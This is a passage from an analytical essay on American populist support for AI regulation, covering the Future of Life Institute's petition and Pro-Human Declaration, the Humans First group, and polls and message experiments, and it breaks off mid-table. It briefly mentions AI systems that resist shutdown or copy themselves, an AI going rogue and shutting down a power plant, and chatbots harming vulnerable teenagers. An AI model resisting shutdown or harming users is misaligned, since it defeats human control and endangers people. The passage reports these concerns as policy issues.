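Josh Hawley, the Republican senator from Missouri, argues on behalf of workers. In Woolf's *How MAGA learned to love AI safety*, an advocate for AI safeguards names him among the first lawmakers who wanted to kill a proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws in 2025. The argument about workers doesn't depend on AI causing a catastrophe, because a warehouse crew replaced by machines is worse off however safe the machines are.

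Joe Allen, a former concert rigger who worked on Bannon's podcast for five years, makes a religious argument. He mainly attacks transhumanism, the belief that technology can lift people above the limits of the human condition, and he thinks this belief is common among the people running the AI boom. Allen told Woolf that building AI was among "the most blasphemous endeavors" because its makers first copy the human mind and then try to create something greater, "a de facto God". Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, sees the same objection among evangelicals, who believe that God made humans in his image and that nothing should supersede them. Michael Toscano of the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative think tank, accuses Silicon Valley and the federal government of jointly pursuing "a transhumanist project to supplant the human person".

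Allen has never been convinced that AI will lead to collective ruin, according to Transformer's *The Jan 6 organizer getting conservatives riled up about AI*. He would still object to superintelligence if researchers solved every safety problem, because he would see even a perfectly obedient one as an artificial god. That limits what safety groups can offer him, since tests and audits can show that a machine is under control but not that it isn't an idol. Many Christians are less strict. A group of ministers who wrote to the White House in May 2025 said they wanted the AI revolution to accelerate "responsibly". One of them, the pastor Jeff Grenell, lets his students use AI to outline a text as long as they write it themselves.

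Republican state legislators have tended to talk about children. Angela Paxton, a Texas state senator, learned of the proposed ban on state laws just after Texas had passed protections for children that the ban would have undone. "We don't beta-test on our kids", she told Woolf. She spoke as a mother and grandmother with more than twenty years as a teacher and school counsellor, and she did not mention catastrophe. She is also not much of a populist. She wants Texas to remain a "light touch" state, praises its AI companies and describes no corrupt elite. Allen, by contrast, does describe one, warning parents not to hand over their children's minds to "tech oligarchs".

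The child-protection argument also has witnesses who are hard to dismiss as elites. Matthew and Maria Raine, who are suing OpenAI, testified to Congress in September 2025 about their sixteen-year-old son Adam, who died by suicide after conversations with a chatbot. A senator can understand their concern without a theory about future AI. But their experience supports rules about how chatbots treat vulnerable users, and rules about bioweapons or AI that escapes control would need a separate argument.

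### Witnesses against their own industry

Populists who distrust experts often make an exception for those who criticize their own side. Bannon has signed the same appeals as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who are among the most eminent scientists. A scientist who says that the companies exploiting his work are reckless looks more like a witness against an economic elite than a member of an academic elite telling people what they may not build.

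Employees who resign fit this role even better. Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who had earlier worked at OpenAI, quit Anthropic in September 2026. Free Press Journal's *Meet Jacob Coxon* (2026) says he had worked on training models at both companies and thought they were moving too quickly towards AI that improves itself. He accused them of "gambling with our lives" in posts that 100 million people saw, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). He also wrote that people building AI "earnestly believe" that it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. This is both a warning about the technology and a claim about what insiders think, which Coxon was in a good position to know.

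Within a week, the Future of Life Institute had added Coxon to the programme of a rally with Sanders and Bannon. Curi, announcing the line-up, called him "an industry insider" and listed him alongside "the face of the progressive movement and a leading MAGA voice". Sanders and Bannon could express anger at the oligarchs, while Coxon could tell the audience that the danger was real without asking them to trust a university or a government agency.

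It is hard to accuse Coxon of seeking regulatory capture, because he no longer works for a company that might benefit from the rules. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly replied that Coxon was correct and that Anthropic had no plan yet. A cynic could call this reply marketing because Hubinger still works there, but publicly saying that Anthropic has no plan would be an unusual way to promote the company.

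Coxon's sincerity does not make him right, and resignations are a biased sample of what insiders believe. A researcher who thinks the danger is overblown has no reason to quit in protest, and no rally organiser would invite him to speak if he did. An audience that hears only from people who resigned will overestimate how much the people who build AI agree with each other.

People may believe Coxon because he broke with a rich company, and still have little faith in the auditor who would inspect that company every year under a safety law. Officials have nonetheless been quick to seek his help. In October, Julie Menin, speaker of the New York City Council, asked him to testify at a hearing on a package of AI bills, where representatives of the big AI companies would also appear (The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026)).

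### From a petition to a rally

The Future of Life Institute has done more than any other organisation to get these people into the same room. It began with a petition. On 22 October 2025, a date that Bloomberg Government's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) confirms, the institute published a single-sentence appeal. The text, in the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence that nobody should lift before two conditions hold:

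- "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably"
- "strong public buy-in"

The signers included Hinton, Bengio, Bannon, the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck, Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and the retired admiral Mike Mullen. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) also lists the evangelical leaders Johnnie Moore and Walter Kim. The number of signers has since passed 71,000. A short preamble mentions "potential human extinction" only at the end of a list that starts with people becoming economically obsolete.

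The two conditions give experts and the public a veto each. Someone who trusts scientists can sign because of the first, and a populist because of the second. The wording leaves open what should happen if scientists declare superintelligence safe and the public still opposes it, or the other way round. The religious objection fits neither condition well, since Allen would presumably consider superintelligence a worse idol if the public supported it.

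Max Tegmark, then the institute's president, promoted the petition by saying "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". He was describing the public as nearly unanimous, as populists often do. The figure seems to come from the institute's own poll, in which 5% supported the status quo of unregulated development. The remaining 95% would include anyone who had no opinion. A smaller majority, 64%, said that superintelligence should wait until scientists agree it is safe.

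The next project was a broader list of principles. The institute invited about 90 political, religious and community leaders to a hotel in New Orleans without telling them who else was coming. The Institute for Family Studies' *Inside the secret meeting that led to the AI political resistance* (2026), a reposted news story, describes church leaders and conservative academics sitting beside trade unionists. The Future of Life Institute's *Keep The Future Human* (2026) includes the agenda, which dates the meeting to 26–28 January and credits the institute with writing the preamble. Hardin says the coalition wrote the declaration in several workshops and met in New Orleans to ratify it. So the guests had a real part in the text, though a safety group chose them and framed the problem.

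The institute released *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) on 4 March, with 33 principles under five headings. Some come straight from the safety movement, such as a ban on superintelligence on the same two conditions, a compulsory off-switch, and a ban on systems that can copy themselves or resist being shut down. Others give each of the partners something to take home:

- For opponents of concentrated wealth, no AI monopolies and no government bailouts for AI companies.
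- For parents, no chatbots that exploit children's emotional attachment, and criminal penalties for executives responsible for prohibited products aimed at children.
- For religious conservatives, no legal personhood for AI and protection for families and faith communities.

Bannon and Beck signed, as did the left-wing campaigner Ralph Nader, Bengio, the American Federation of Teachers and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA. More than 900 people and 313 organisations have now joined them. Ben Cumming, the institute's head of communications, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that no other issue had Bannon, Nader, Beck and Sanders "fighting for the same thing".

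The words "extinction" and "existential" do not appear in the declaration. Its preamble warns of a "race to replace" humans, first as creators and companions and then in most jobs. A worker, a priest and a safety researcher can each interpret that warning differently. The safety groups kept their most drastic demand but left out their most distinctive reason for it, the risk of extinction. That was sensible politics, but it makes a signature on the declaration poor evidence that the signer fears extinction too.

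The technology arm of the AFL-CIO, the main American union federation, supported "the spirit" of the principles. In a statement of its own, it asked for stronger bargaining rights, copyright protection and a say for workers in how companies develop AI. It also stressed the technology's limitations and said that AI does not replace the hands-on experience many jobs require, which sets it apart from people who expect machines to outthink humanity within a decade. On the employers' side, Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI business, also signed a document saying that AI companies must not have undue influence over the rules that govern them.

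The Pro-Human Assembly, the rally with Coxon on the programme, followed in Washington on 15 September 2026. The institute organised it, and several hundred people came. It had no single text to sign, but speakers shared a general demand for stronger safeguards and more human control. Sanders told the crowd that regulating AI was "as American as apple pie". He wanted a treaty with China, while Bannon wanted to cut China off from American chips. The announced speakers also included Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator; Greg Casar, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus; Randi Weingarten of the teachers' federation; and the Catholic archbishop of San Francisco. Megan Garcia, whose son died by suicide after interacting with a chatbot, came to ask for laws that protect children.

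### Humans First

Humans First is a safety group's attempt to build a populist movement from scratch. By May 2025, Allen was using the phrase "humans first" to sum up his beliefs. That year he met Dan Hendrycks and Oliver Zhang, who run the Center for AI Safety, and by his account they began discussing a new organisation in the summer. Allen thought their warnings were probably exaggerated but strong enough to start a social movement. In January 2026, Zhang and a colleague incorporated what became Humans First, and the centre gave it a start-up loan, according to Transformer.

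It was meant to be nonpartisan, with a coalition on the left led by Alexander McCoy, a progressive organiser, and one on the right led by Amy Kremer. Kremer describes herself as the founder of the modern Tea Party, the conservative protest movement that began in 2009. She later campaigned to overturn Trump's election defeat and helped to organise the rally that preceded the attack on the Capitol on 6 January 2021, though she took no part in the attack. Steinhauser, a former Tea Party organiser, recommended her because she was good at drawing large crowds.

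In March the group held town halls around the country. A Spitfire News reporter attended one in a Manhattan church, where the audience of more than fifty leaned liberal. The organisers asked politicians to pledge to refuse money from eleven "Big AI" companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, and from those companies' largest investors. They also suggested that AI might surpass human intelligence and kill everyone. Most of the people the reporter spoke to at length had more immediate worries. A student feared for entry-level jobs, and a therapist had patients who took their dilemmas to flattering chatbots. McCoy saw no conflict between these worries and the fear of extinction. In Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, he said of everyday concerns that "these are the things that people are feeling right now", and that having them did not mean people disbelieved in Skynet, the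 murderous AI of the *Terminator* films.

Humans First was nonpartisan for about a month. In April it relaunched as a group of "grassroots conservatives" with Kremer as chair. She told the Washington Examiner (*From effective altruists to MAGA*, 2026) that left and right speak and work in completely different ways, and that a joint organisation "just wasn't going to work". In Transformer's view, criticism from people close to Trump was also a major reason for the change. McCoy has since left, as has Allen, who did not want to join a partisan camp.

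In May, soon after the leadership changed, more than 60 Trump loyalists, including Bannon, signed a Humans First letter asking the president to have the most powerful new models examined and approved before release. In August Sacks mocked this kind of compulsory approval as a "DMV for AI". It would also need a large staff of expert testers, and Kremer's movement has been hostile to government experts. In the relaunch announcement she attacked the technology companies for silencing people "who questioned the COVID narrative", and her spokesman has referred to "Fauci cultists", after the official who led much of the American response to the pandemic. The letter may have been acceptable because it leaves the decision to Trump.

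Critics on the right say that Humans First is an elite project presented as a populist one. They connect it to effective altruism, a philosophy and movement that seeks the most effective ways to do good, whose donors pay for much AI safety work. Jordan Schachtel made this charge most fully in dossier.today's *Astroturf and EA Dollars*. "Astroturf" is the usual insult for a campaign that rich interests disguise as a spontaneous one. Schachtel argues that conservatives distrust the movement's Bay Area donors, so it needed a group that did not appear to come from them, and it gave Humans First "populist aesthetics" and "grassroots framing".

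Kremer answers that she is not for sale. She says that Humans First was independent by the time she joined, that it has taken nothing from Dustin Moskovitz, and that he had not donated to the Center for AI Safety for several years. She told Transformer that until recently she did not know what effective altruism was.

The critics are right about where Humans First came from. The centre's staff set it up, lent it money and asked around for a conservative to lead half of it, which is hard to reconcile with Kremer's claim that it had already separated when she arrived. Moskovitz's foundation had given the centre more than $10.5 million by early 2024. Transformer, which discloses that the same foundation is its own main funder, asked about the loan. Kremer said the group had not repaid it, but she would not say how large it was. The group did not answer a question about other funders. Humans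 First accuses its opponents of buying politicians, so it should be more open about its own funding.

The evidence that donors control it is much weaker. Its pledge committed politicians to refusing money from Anthropic, in which Moskovitz invested. Since the relaunch it has focused more on fighting data centres, and Kremer has filled it with veterans of Trump's campaigns, who are unlikely to join a progressive plot. Some of the accusers also have rich backers. Nathan Leamer, who compared Kremer to a leader of the storming of the Bastille, helps run the advocacy arm of a super PAC supported by Andreessen Horowitz and a co-founder of OpenAI.

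Donors also did not have to invent the anger. In the summer of 2026, more than thirty people protested against a data centre in Kenilworth, New Jersey, through wildfire smoke and then heavy rain, during a day of protest called by Humans First. They included Democrats, Republicans and people who disliked both parties. Few knew more about the national group than its name. Renee Spaziani, who helped to organise the protest, learned about Kremer's part in January 6 from a journalist that day, and said, "My focus is on opposing the data center."

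## What surveys and message experiments show

The protesters in Kenilworth came from both parties, as do the Americans who want tougher rules on AI. Pollsters have asked about this often enough in 2026 to leave little doubt. It is less clear what politicians can do with this agreement, because people can worry about AI without wanting a law, want a law but dislike the one proposed, or support the proposed law but not care enough for it to affect their vote.

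### How far the parties agree

In a June 2025 survey by the Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan polling organisation, 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life. In Pew's June 2026 survey, 52% of all adults felt this way, up from 37% in 2021, and only 9% were more excited than concerned.

The parties differ more about the pace of development. AP-NORC, a polling partnership between the Associated Press and the University of Chicago's research organisation, surveyed 2,140 adults in late September 2026. Labow (2026) reports in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* that 64% thought AI was developing too quickly, and that Democrats were 22 percentage points more likely to think so than Republicans. The overall figure looks solid, since 63% said much the same in Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), a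 February survey of 5,119 adults.

The best evidence on how opinion has changed comes from two surveys by the Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania. *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* gives results from the first, of 1,330 adult citizens in February and March 2026. The second surveyed 1,320 people in June and July, 1,241 of whom had also answered in the spring. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports both sets of answers. The share who said the government had done too little to regulate AI rose from 65% in the spring to 68% in the summer, a change small enough to be due to chance.

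Other pollsters worded their questions about regulation differently and got similar answers. In October, Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found 66% support for more regulation, up six points from December 2025, while only 12% wanted less. A Reuters/Ipsos poll the same month found that most voters thought Trump's administration and Congress were not taking AI's risks seriously enough, according to Political Wire's *Most Say Trump, Congress Don't Take AI Risks Seriously* (2026).

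Here are the party figures from the most recent of these surveys:

| Answer | Democrats | Republicans | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI will be bad for the country over the next ten years | 41% | 36% | Annenberg Public Policy Center |
| AI will be bad for jobs | 66% | 50% | Annenberg Public Policy Center |
| AI is developing too fast | 76% | 54% | Labow |
| The government has done too little to regulate AI | 80% | 58% | Annenberg Public Policy Center |
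| There should be more regulation of AI | 74% | 61% | Navigator Research |
| Oppose new data centres in their own area | 69% | 54% | Annenberg Public Policy Center |

Democrats favor AI regulation more than Republicans do, but most Republicans want it too. Most Republicans who don't want more regulation are content with things as they are. Very few people in either party think the government has regulated AI too much (8% of Democrats and 9% of Republicans in Annenberg's summer survey). Even among people who expected AI's effects to be very positive, 43% thought in the spring that the government had done too little.

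Independents' views are less clear. Annenberg announced that 72% of them thought in the spring that the government had done too little, but the later tables give 61% for the same survey. In the tables, independents include people who did not state a party, which may explain part of the difference. The whole group contains only 162 people.

Opinion moved most on data centres. Opposition to building them nearby rose from 49% to 61% in about four months, and from 39% to 54% among Republicans. The overall rise is far too large to be due to chance.

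Support for AI regulation mostly does not shrink when "more regulation" becomes a particular rule. In a Harvard CAPS/Harris poll, 74% of voters wanted a bipartisan government agency to regulate AI, according to MediaPost's *Poll* (2026). Baeza Garcia (2026), in *Survey shows bipartisan support for federal AI safety regulations*, reported strong support in both parties for a federal AI agency and for a government-designed test to hold developers accountable.

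The most detailed questions come from the Institute for Family Studies, the conservative think tank where Michael Toscano works. Toscano and Stone (2026), in *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed almost 6,200 Americans. About 80% wanted Congress to make AI companies legally liable for harms to children, and 76% wanted employers to have to report layoffs that AI caused. They also asked when a company should face major fines or penalties:

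- 70% said it should if its AI convinced a depressed teenager to commit suicide.
- 70% said it should if its AI gave instructions to a terrorist.
- 69% said it should if its AI went rogue and shut down a power plant.
- 58% said it should if its AI caused a major error in a legal case.
- 43% said it should if its AI gave a student incorrect study help.

People were as willing to punish a company for a catastrophe as for a child's death, so safety groups can write a liability law that covers both. However, these rules are easy to like because AI companies appear to bear all the costs.

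Opinion is less clear on whether the federal government or the states should act. Toscano and Stone found that 62% wanted states to be free to regulate AI. Yet in Annenberg's spring survey, 52% wanted the federal government to take the lead, 15% preferred the states and 33% were not sure. Supporters and opponents of preemption, a federal measure that stops states from making or enforcing their own AI laws, can therefore both cite survey results in their favor.

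### Where party lines already show

A study by Sophie Borwein, Beatrice Magistro and three colleagues in *Public Opinion Quarterly* shows less agreement. According to Dolan (2026), in *New research warns of a looming partisan battle over artificial intelligence*, they surveyed about 6,000 adults in the United States and Canada. They asked about causal beliefs, meaning what people think AI will do to prices, product quality and jobs, and whether it will help workers or replace them.

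Borwein and her colleagues then used latent class analysis, a statistical method that groups people whose answers follow similar patterns, without using their age, income or party to form the groups. Of the four groups it produced, the most supportive expected AI to assist workers and bring cheaper, better products. The most threatened expected companies to replace workers to save money, and consumers to suffer as well.

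People who felt threatened preferred to delay or stop job losses, for example through heavy regulation or bans on some automated systems. Optimists preferred to help workers adapt through retraining, education or financial support. These beliefs correlated with party preferences, and the researchers concluded that politicians could easily exploit the divide.

This is compatible with the polls, partly because Borwein and her colleagues asked about the economy, where the parties are further apart. In Annenberg's summer survey, Democrats were only 5 points more likely than Republicans to expect AI to harm the country overall, but 16 points more likely to expect harm to jobs and 21 points more likely to expect harm to the environment. A belief that is more common among Democrats can also be widespread among Republicans, half of whom expect AI to be bad for jobs.

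In the AP-NORC poll, about eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said so about protecting workers. Large majorities in both parties agreed. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that Republicans cared more about economic growth and competition with China, while Democrats cared more about limiting environmental damage.

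So the parties share several fears but are less likely to agree on a remedy. A bill to block automation would appeal to people who feel threatened and put off people who want retraining, even if both groups had told a pollster that the government was doing too little. The study measured beliefs at one point in time, though, and Dolan notes that direct experience of AI at work could change them in either direction.

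### Which messages people prefer

Toscano and Stone also tested the rhetoric of the AI debate directly. They showed respondents quotations from five public figures in random order, with the names removed. The share who agreed with each was:

- 60% for Pope Leo XIV, who asked the builders of AI to cultivate "moral discernment" and to respect justice and life.
- 44% for Josh Hawley, who said AI works against "the working man" and helps to install "a rich and powerful elite".
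- 38% for Sam Altman, who said that faster scientific progress could make the future vastly better.
- 35% for David Sacks, who wanted to clear away red tape and help American companies win.
- 32% for Marc Andreessen, who called AI possibly the best thing civilisation has created and its development a moral obligation.

Hawley's attack on the elite drew more agreement than any statement from the industry, but it led Altman's hopeful statement by only six points and fell well short of a majority. The most popular quotation attacked no one and is difficult to object to, and an AI company could use it in its own publicity. Only a minority disagreed with each of the industry's statements. Andreessen's split the public almost evenly, with 31% disagreeing, while 21% disagreed with Sacks's and 18% with Altman's. More than a third of respondents took neither side on each of these three.

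The quotations differ in length, tone and subject, so the gap between Hawley and Andreessen does not measure how much anti-elitism adds to a message. Hawley's statement makes several claims, and a person could agree that AI threatens workers without having any view about elites. The institute has campaigned against preemption, but Toscano and Stone say they tried to word every question neutrally, and several respondents complained that the survey favoured the AI industry. Those complaints offer some reassurance, though they may mostly show how much those respondents disliked AI.

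A British survey comes closer to testing a populist frame, a way of presenting an issue that defines who is to blame, what the harm is and what should be done. *UK Compass*, a report by the research groups Diffusion.Au and CPS Insights, used data YouGov collected from 2,911 adults in December 2025. The sample included extra respondents from ethnic minorities and marginal constituencies, and weighting reduced the effective sample size to 2,774.

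One question offered a choice between a frame about reining in the power of technology billionaires and a pro-business alternative. Even most voters for Reform UK, the party of the populist right, preferred the anti-billionaire frame. It was the only frame in the study that appealed to both Reform voters and supporters of the Greens, on the progressive left. It also matched what people already believed. One focus group participant, asked who would gain, said, "Not us. Just the billionaires," and 68% of people thought AI would mainly benefit the wealthiest households and corporations.

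These results support the idea that anger at rich technologists can connect the left with the populist right, but American politicians may find that anger harder to use. Because two parties dominate in the United States, Americans who resemble Reform voters and those who resemble traditional Conservatives mostly vote Republican. A Republican who attacks technology billionaires therefore risks putting off more business-minded supporters.

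*UK Compass* also suggests why agreement about who is to blame might not last. About 85% of respondents wanted stronger laws to make AI safe, but 80% distrusted the government's ability to control it. Among voters leaving Labour, those who still trusted the state to act tended to move to the Greens, while those who didn't trust it tended to move to Reform. Both groups can dislike billionaires, but supporting a powerful new regulator would require Reform's recruits to rely on a state they tend to distrust.

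The researchers also played five policy messages to respondents, who moved a dial between 0 and 100 to rate how persuasive each moment was. The best messages all blamed a specific actor, described a tangible consequence and proposed a clear remedy. A hopeful message that blamed nobody scored well while people listened, but lost support when they thought about it afterwards.

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) compared eighteen messages about AI to see which harms campaigners should mention. The messages covered six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk (the risk that AI could wipe out humanity). The survey of 1,063 Americans ran on 20 and 21 October 2025. Each person answered fifteen questions, each showing four of the messages. They picked the message most likely to make them act, for instance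 by signing a petition or contacting a representative, and the one least likely to. Each person therefore saw a typical message about three times, each time alongside different messages.

This method forces people to choose, so they can't say that everything is important, as survey respondents often do. Messages about jobs ranked first, followed by messages about children, which performed most consistently. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well, mainly among Trump voters and the oldest respondents. Existential risk ranked last. It was the worst or second-worst theme for most groups and did a little better only among people aged 18 to 24, who ranked it fourth of six.

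Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and struggle to care about dangers unlike anything in their own lives. These explanations are plausible, but the survey did not test them and only shows which messages people preferred.

The ranking supports the decision to leave the word "extinction" out of the Pro-Human Declaration, which appeared a few months later. It is less encouraging for campaigns aimed mainly at the rich, because inequality was one of the weaker themes, although it appealed to people aged 25 to 34. The British results do not necessarily conflict with this, since a message about inequality can lose to one about jobs and still beat a pro-business argument. Bernie Sanders combines the two themes by telling audiences that billionaires are coming for their jobs, which may well work better than complaining about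 wealth in general.

The study has its own limits. Its authors work for campaigning and policy organisations and set out to argue that the safety movement should change its message. The method ranks messages against each other, so a theme can come last and still persuade some people. The ranking could also be out of date. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) reports that by September 2026 a Politico poll found that 63% of respondents saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity. Some voters now connect the concrete danger with the catastrophic one. Ron Theusch, a truck driver from rural Minnesota, told Ortutay and Sanders that his main worry was self-driving trucks taking his job, then brought up the killer robots in *Terminator*.

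### From agreement to action

Preferring a message is easier than acting on it. Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026), in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, ran a large experiment that measured both opinions and actions. They surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy between 10 October and 4 November 2024. At random, they gave each person either no message or one of three invented political statements about automation and AI:

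- An optimistic statement said that AI would raise productivity and create jobs, and promised policies to promote it.
- A pessimistic statement said that AI would reduce jobs and worsen working conditions, and promised policies to protect workers.
- A balanced statement said that the future was uncertain and combined the two sets of arguments and promises.

Afterwards the researchers asked respondents whether politicians should intervene. Respondents could also choose one of three petitions, each matching one of the three statements, and follow a link to sign it on Change.org.

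Even without a message, 64% of people wanted politicians to intervene. The pessimistic statement raised this by 6.7 percentage points and the balanced one by 4.0, while the optimistic one lowered it by 2.6. The pessimistic statement also made people 12.1 points more likely to mention job losses when they explained their answer. Warnings about jobs therefore changed opinions, at least during the survey.

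According to the paper's subtitle, politicising AI "reduces mobilization potential". That reduction came from the optimistic and balanced statements, which lowered people's willingness to sign any petition by 3.0 and 3.5 points. The pessimistic statement, the closest to what Sanders or Hawley might say, had no significant effect on willingness to sign. The experiment gives campaigners no reason to think that warning about jobs makes people less or more likely to act.

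People who read the optimistic statement mainly abandoned the petition for protecting workers, while those who read the balanced statement mainly abandoned the petition for promoting AI. An optimistic account of AI can therefore lose the campaign for regulation some signatures. Battiston and colleagues found that the overall fall in willingness to sign came from people without firm views about AI. One possible explanation is that hearing an argument for AI made some of them less sure that the matter was urgent.

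Almost 43% of the sample said they intended to sign a petition, but only about 3% did. Of those who signed, 52% chose the balanced petition, 36% the pessimistic one and 12% the optimistic one. The researchers point out that 3% of a large country is still millions of people, but a real campaign could not show its petition to every adult or pay them all to read it.

The changes in opinion did not last. When Battiston and colleagues surveyed 2,991 of the respondents again about two months later, the groups no longer differed in their demand for intervention or in their support for any particular policy. Reading one short text is a weak test of how a political movement could change opinion by repeating its message for a year. The experiment was also run before AI became a regular subject of American politics, and it tested warnings about work rather than about extinction.

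The pessimistic statement slightly increased support for remedies that left populists usually want, namely constraints on big technology companies and redistribution, but the other two statements, including the optimistic one, did so by similar amounts. If a politician convinces voters that AI threatens their jobs, they may want the government to act, but not necessarily to break up Google.

### Priority, cost and party loyalty

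Voters who agree that AI needs more regulation may still care more about other problems. Trippenbach and colleagues describe a June 2025 survey of about 2,000 people in each of five countries, in which the public considered AI less important than war, climate change, mental health and unemployment. People in their focus groups cared deeply about losing work, and jobs later did best as a theme. But participants often thought it was up to them to retrain or protect their own position, and rarely connected the risk with politics.

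AI has become more prominent since then. Navigator Research found that Americans increasingly want the president and Congress to make it a priority, but still rank it behind inflation and the economy. This gives politicians some room to ignore the majority. A senator who votes against an AI bill that two-thirds of her voters support may lose few of those supporters if they base their vote on food prices. But the people who care most about the bill, including the companies it covers, will remember how she voted.

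Most survey questions also don't mention what people might have to give up for AI safety. In the AP-NORC poll, about eight in ten adults thought it highly important to keep AI under human control, while slightly fewer than half said the same about competing with China. Those figures don't show whether Americans would give up some of their lead for safety. In the Politico poll, most people thought AI might destroy humanity, but respondents were split on whether it was acceptable to slow down and perhaps fall behind. Trump's voters were particularly likely to prioritize staying ahead of other countries.

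The Pew Research Center (2026) found in June that 30% of Republicans thought China had the more advanced AI, compared with 43% of Democrats. A belief that America is losing therefore does not seem to explain why Republicans worry more about the AI race. The argument that regulation would give up America's lead probably works best on people who believe America is ahead.

The British survey also shows support for safety weakening when it means giving up other benefits. *UK Compass* gave respondents six choices between protection and some economic or practical benefit. On independent oversight, copyright, child safety and control over the country's own technology, they preferred protection by ratios of between three to one and seven to one. But on whether the National Health Service should share patient data with technology companies to improve its services, the two sides were only seven points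 apart. People can easily imagine benefiting from better healthcare, which made the decision much harder.

The experiments provide limited evidence on how opinion holds up against a counter-argument. Battiston and colleagues' balanced statement gave people the case for AI along with the case against, and it still raised demand for intervention by more than half as much as the pessimistic statement did. This suggests that worry about jobs can survive a reply, but the reply was only that AI would bring productivity and new work. Opponents of safety rules have stronger arguments, such as that regulation would hand the future to China or that the warnings come from billionaires with something to gain. A campaign that looks persuasive unopposed could do much worse against those arguments.

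Many people have not settled their views. Annenberg compared its respondents' spring and summer answers on a scale from 0 (no relationship) to 1 (a perfect match). The score was 0.64 for AI's expected impact on the country and 0.55 for data centres. Respondents were giving real opinions rather than answering at random, but many changed their answers within a few months.

Party leaders could also change these opinions. A party cue is a signal from a politician or party that shows supporters which side of an issue their party is on, and Toscano and Stone deliberately left such cues out of their quotations. In ordinary politics, people would soon learn that it was Josh Hawley who said AI serves "a rich and powerful elite". A Democrat who agrees with the statement might then reconsider, and a Republican who dislikes it might warm to it.

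Survey answers about trust in the government to regulate AI follow party control of the White House. In 2024, under Biden, 70% of Republicans had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively, compared with 54% of Democrats. By February 2026, under Trump, the figure had fallen to 61% among Republicans and risen to 74% among Democrats, according to *Americans and AI 2026*. Many people seem to have judged the president rather than the government's ability to inspect a model. The next change of president could easily reverse the figures.

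Opinions about whether to regulate look more stable. Trump has sided with the industry against state AI laws and against a slowdown, which should have been a clear signal to his supporters. Yet the share of Republicans who thought the government had done too little did not fall between Annenberg's two surveys and, if anything, rose from 53% to 58%. Either Republicans had not noticed his position or they did not accept it.

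Neither party has a firm lead in public trust on AI yet. In the AP-NORC poll, 23% of adults trusted Democrats more on AI, 21% trusted Republicans more and 39% trusted neither. Only about half of each party's supporters thought their own side would do better. In the spring, Annenberg asked whether Kamala Harris would have handled eight issues better than Trump. AI regulation produced the smallest partisan gap, but it was still 65 points, with 73% of Democrats and 8% of Republicans saying she would have done better. Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats*, published in September 2026, found a significant advantage for Democrats among voters. AP-NORC surveyed all adults rather than just voters, and polls that make it easy to answer "neither" tend to show smaller leads for either party.

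Toscano and Stone tested whether a candidate's position on AI could outweigh party loyalty. They described a hypothetical candidate for Congress to each respondent, choosing the candidate's party and position on AI at random. Favoring liability for AI companies over harms to children helped candidates of both parties. Favoring preemption hurt Republican candidates in the 17 states where Trump had done best, even among his own voters, but not in the rest of the country. Republicans in those 17 states fear primary challengers more than Democratic opponents, so a conservative rival could use the issue against a sitting member without putting the seat at risk. The random design makes the comparison between positions fair, but respondents were only predicting how they would react to one fact about an imaginary politician, and Toscano and Stone advise taking such predictions "with a grain of salt".

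## Whether distrust of experts weakens support for AI rules

Most Americans want more regulation of AI, but the rules that safety groups propose would mostly leave the details to scientists, auditors and regulators. A voter who distrusts these experts might like a law's aim and still oppose the law. Political scientists have found this kind of resistance on several other scientific subjects. AI is unusual, though, because the public tends to worry about it more than the people who build it do.

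### How researchers measure populism and distrust

Researchers measure populist attitudes by asking people how strongly they agree with a list of statements. Akkerman, Mudde and Zaslove published a well-known list in 2014 that covers hostility to elites, the belief that the people should rule, and a "Manichean" outlook, which sees politics as a fight between good and evil. Some statements combine two of these ideas. For example, agreeing with "I would rather be represented by a citizen than by a specialized politician" takes both a dislike of politicians and some faith in ordinary people.

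The SciPop scale measures science-related populism, which casts academics as the elite. *Populism towards science* describes how the scale's developers tested 17 statements in two representative surveys and kept the eight that worked best in German, French and Italian. The eight cover admiration for ordinary people, dislike of academics, and the claims that the people should control research and decide what is true. One of them, as listed in *Measuring Political and Science Related Populism* (Eberl, Huber and colleagues, 2022), is "We should rely more on common sense and less on scientific studies".

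Distrust of experts is simpler to measure. Merkley built a scale from how much people trust particular groups, such as doctors and economists.

Researchers disagree about how to turn answers about populism into one number. Most of them average the components. Wuttke, Schimpf and Schoen (2020), in *When the Whole Is Greater than the Sum of Its Parts*, object that a populist, by most definitions, has to hold all the component beliefs at once, so a high score on one should not make up for a low score on another. They recommend using the lowest component as the score. Other researchers put each component on a scale from 0 to 1 and multiply them together, which has a similar effect. Here is how the three methods treat three imaginary people who answer on a scale from 1 to 5:

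| Person | Anti-elitism | The people should rule | Good against evil | Average | Lowest | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
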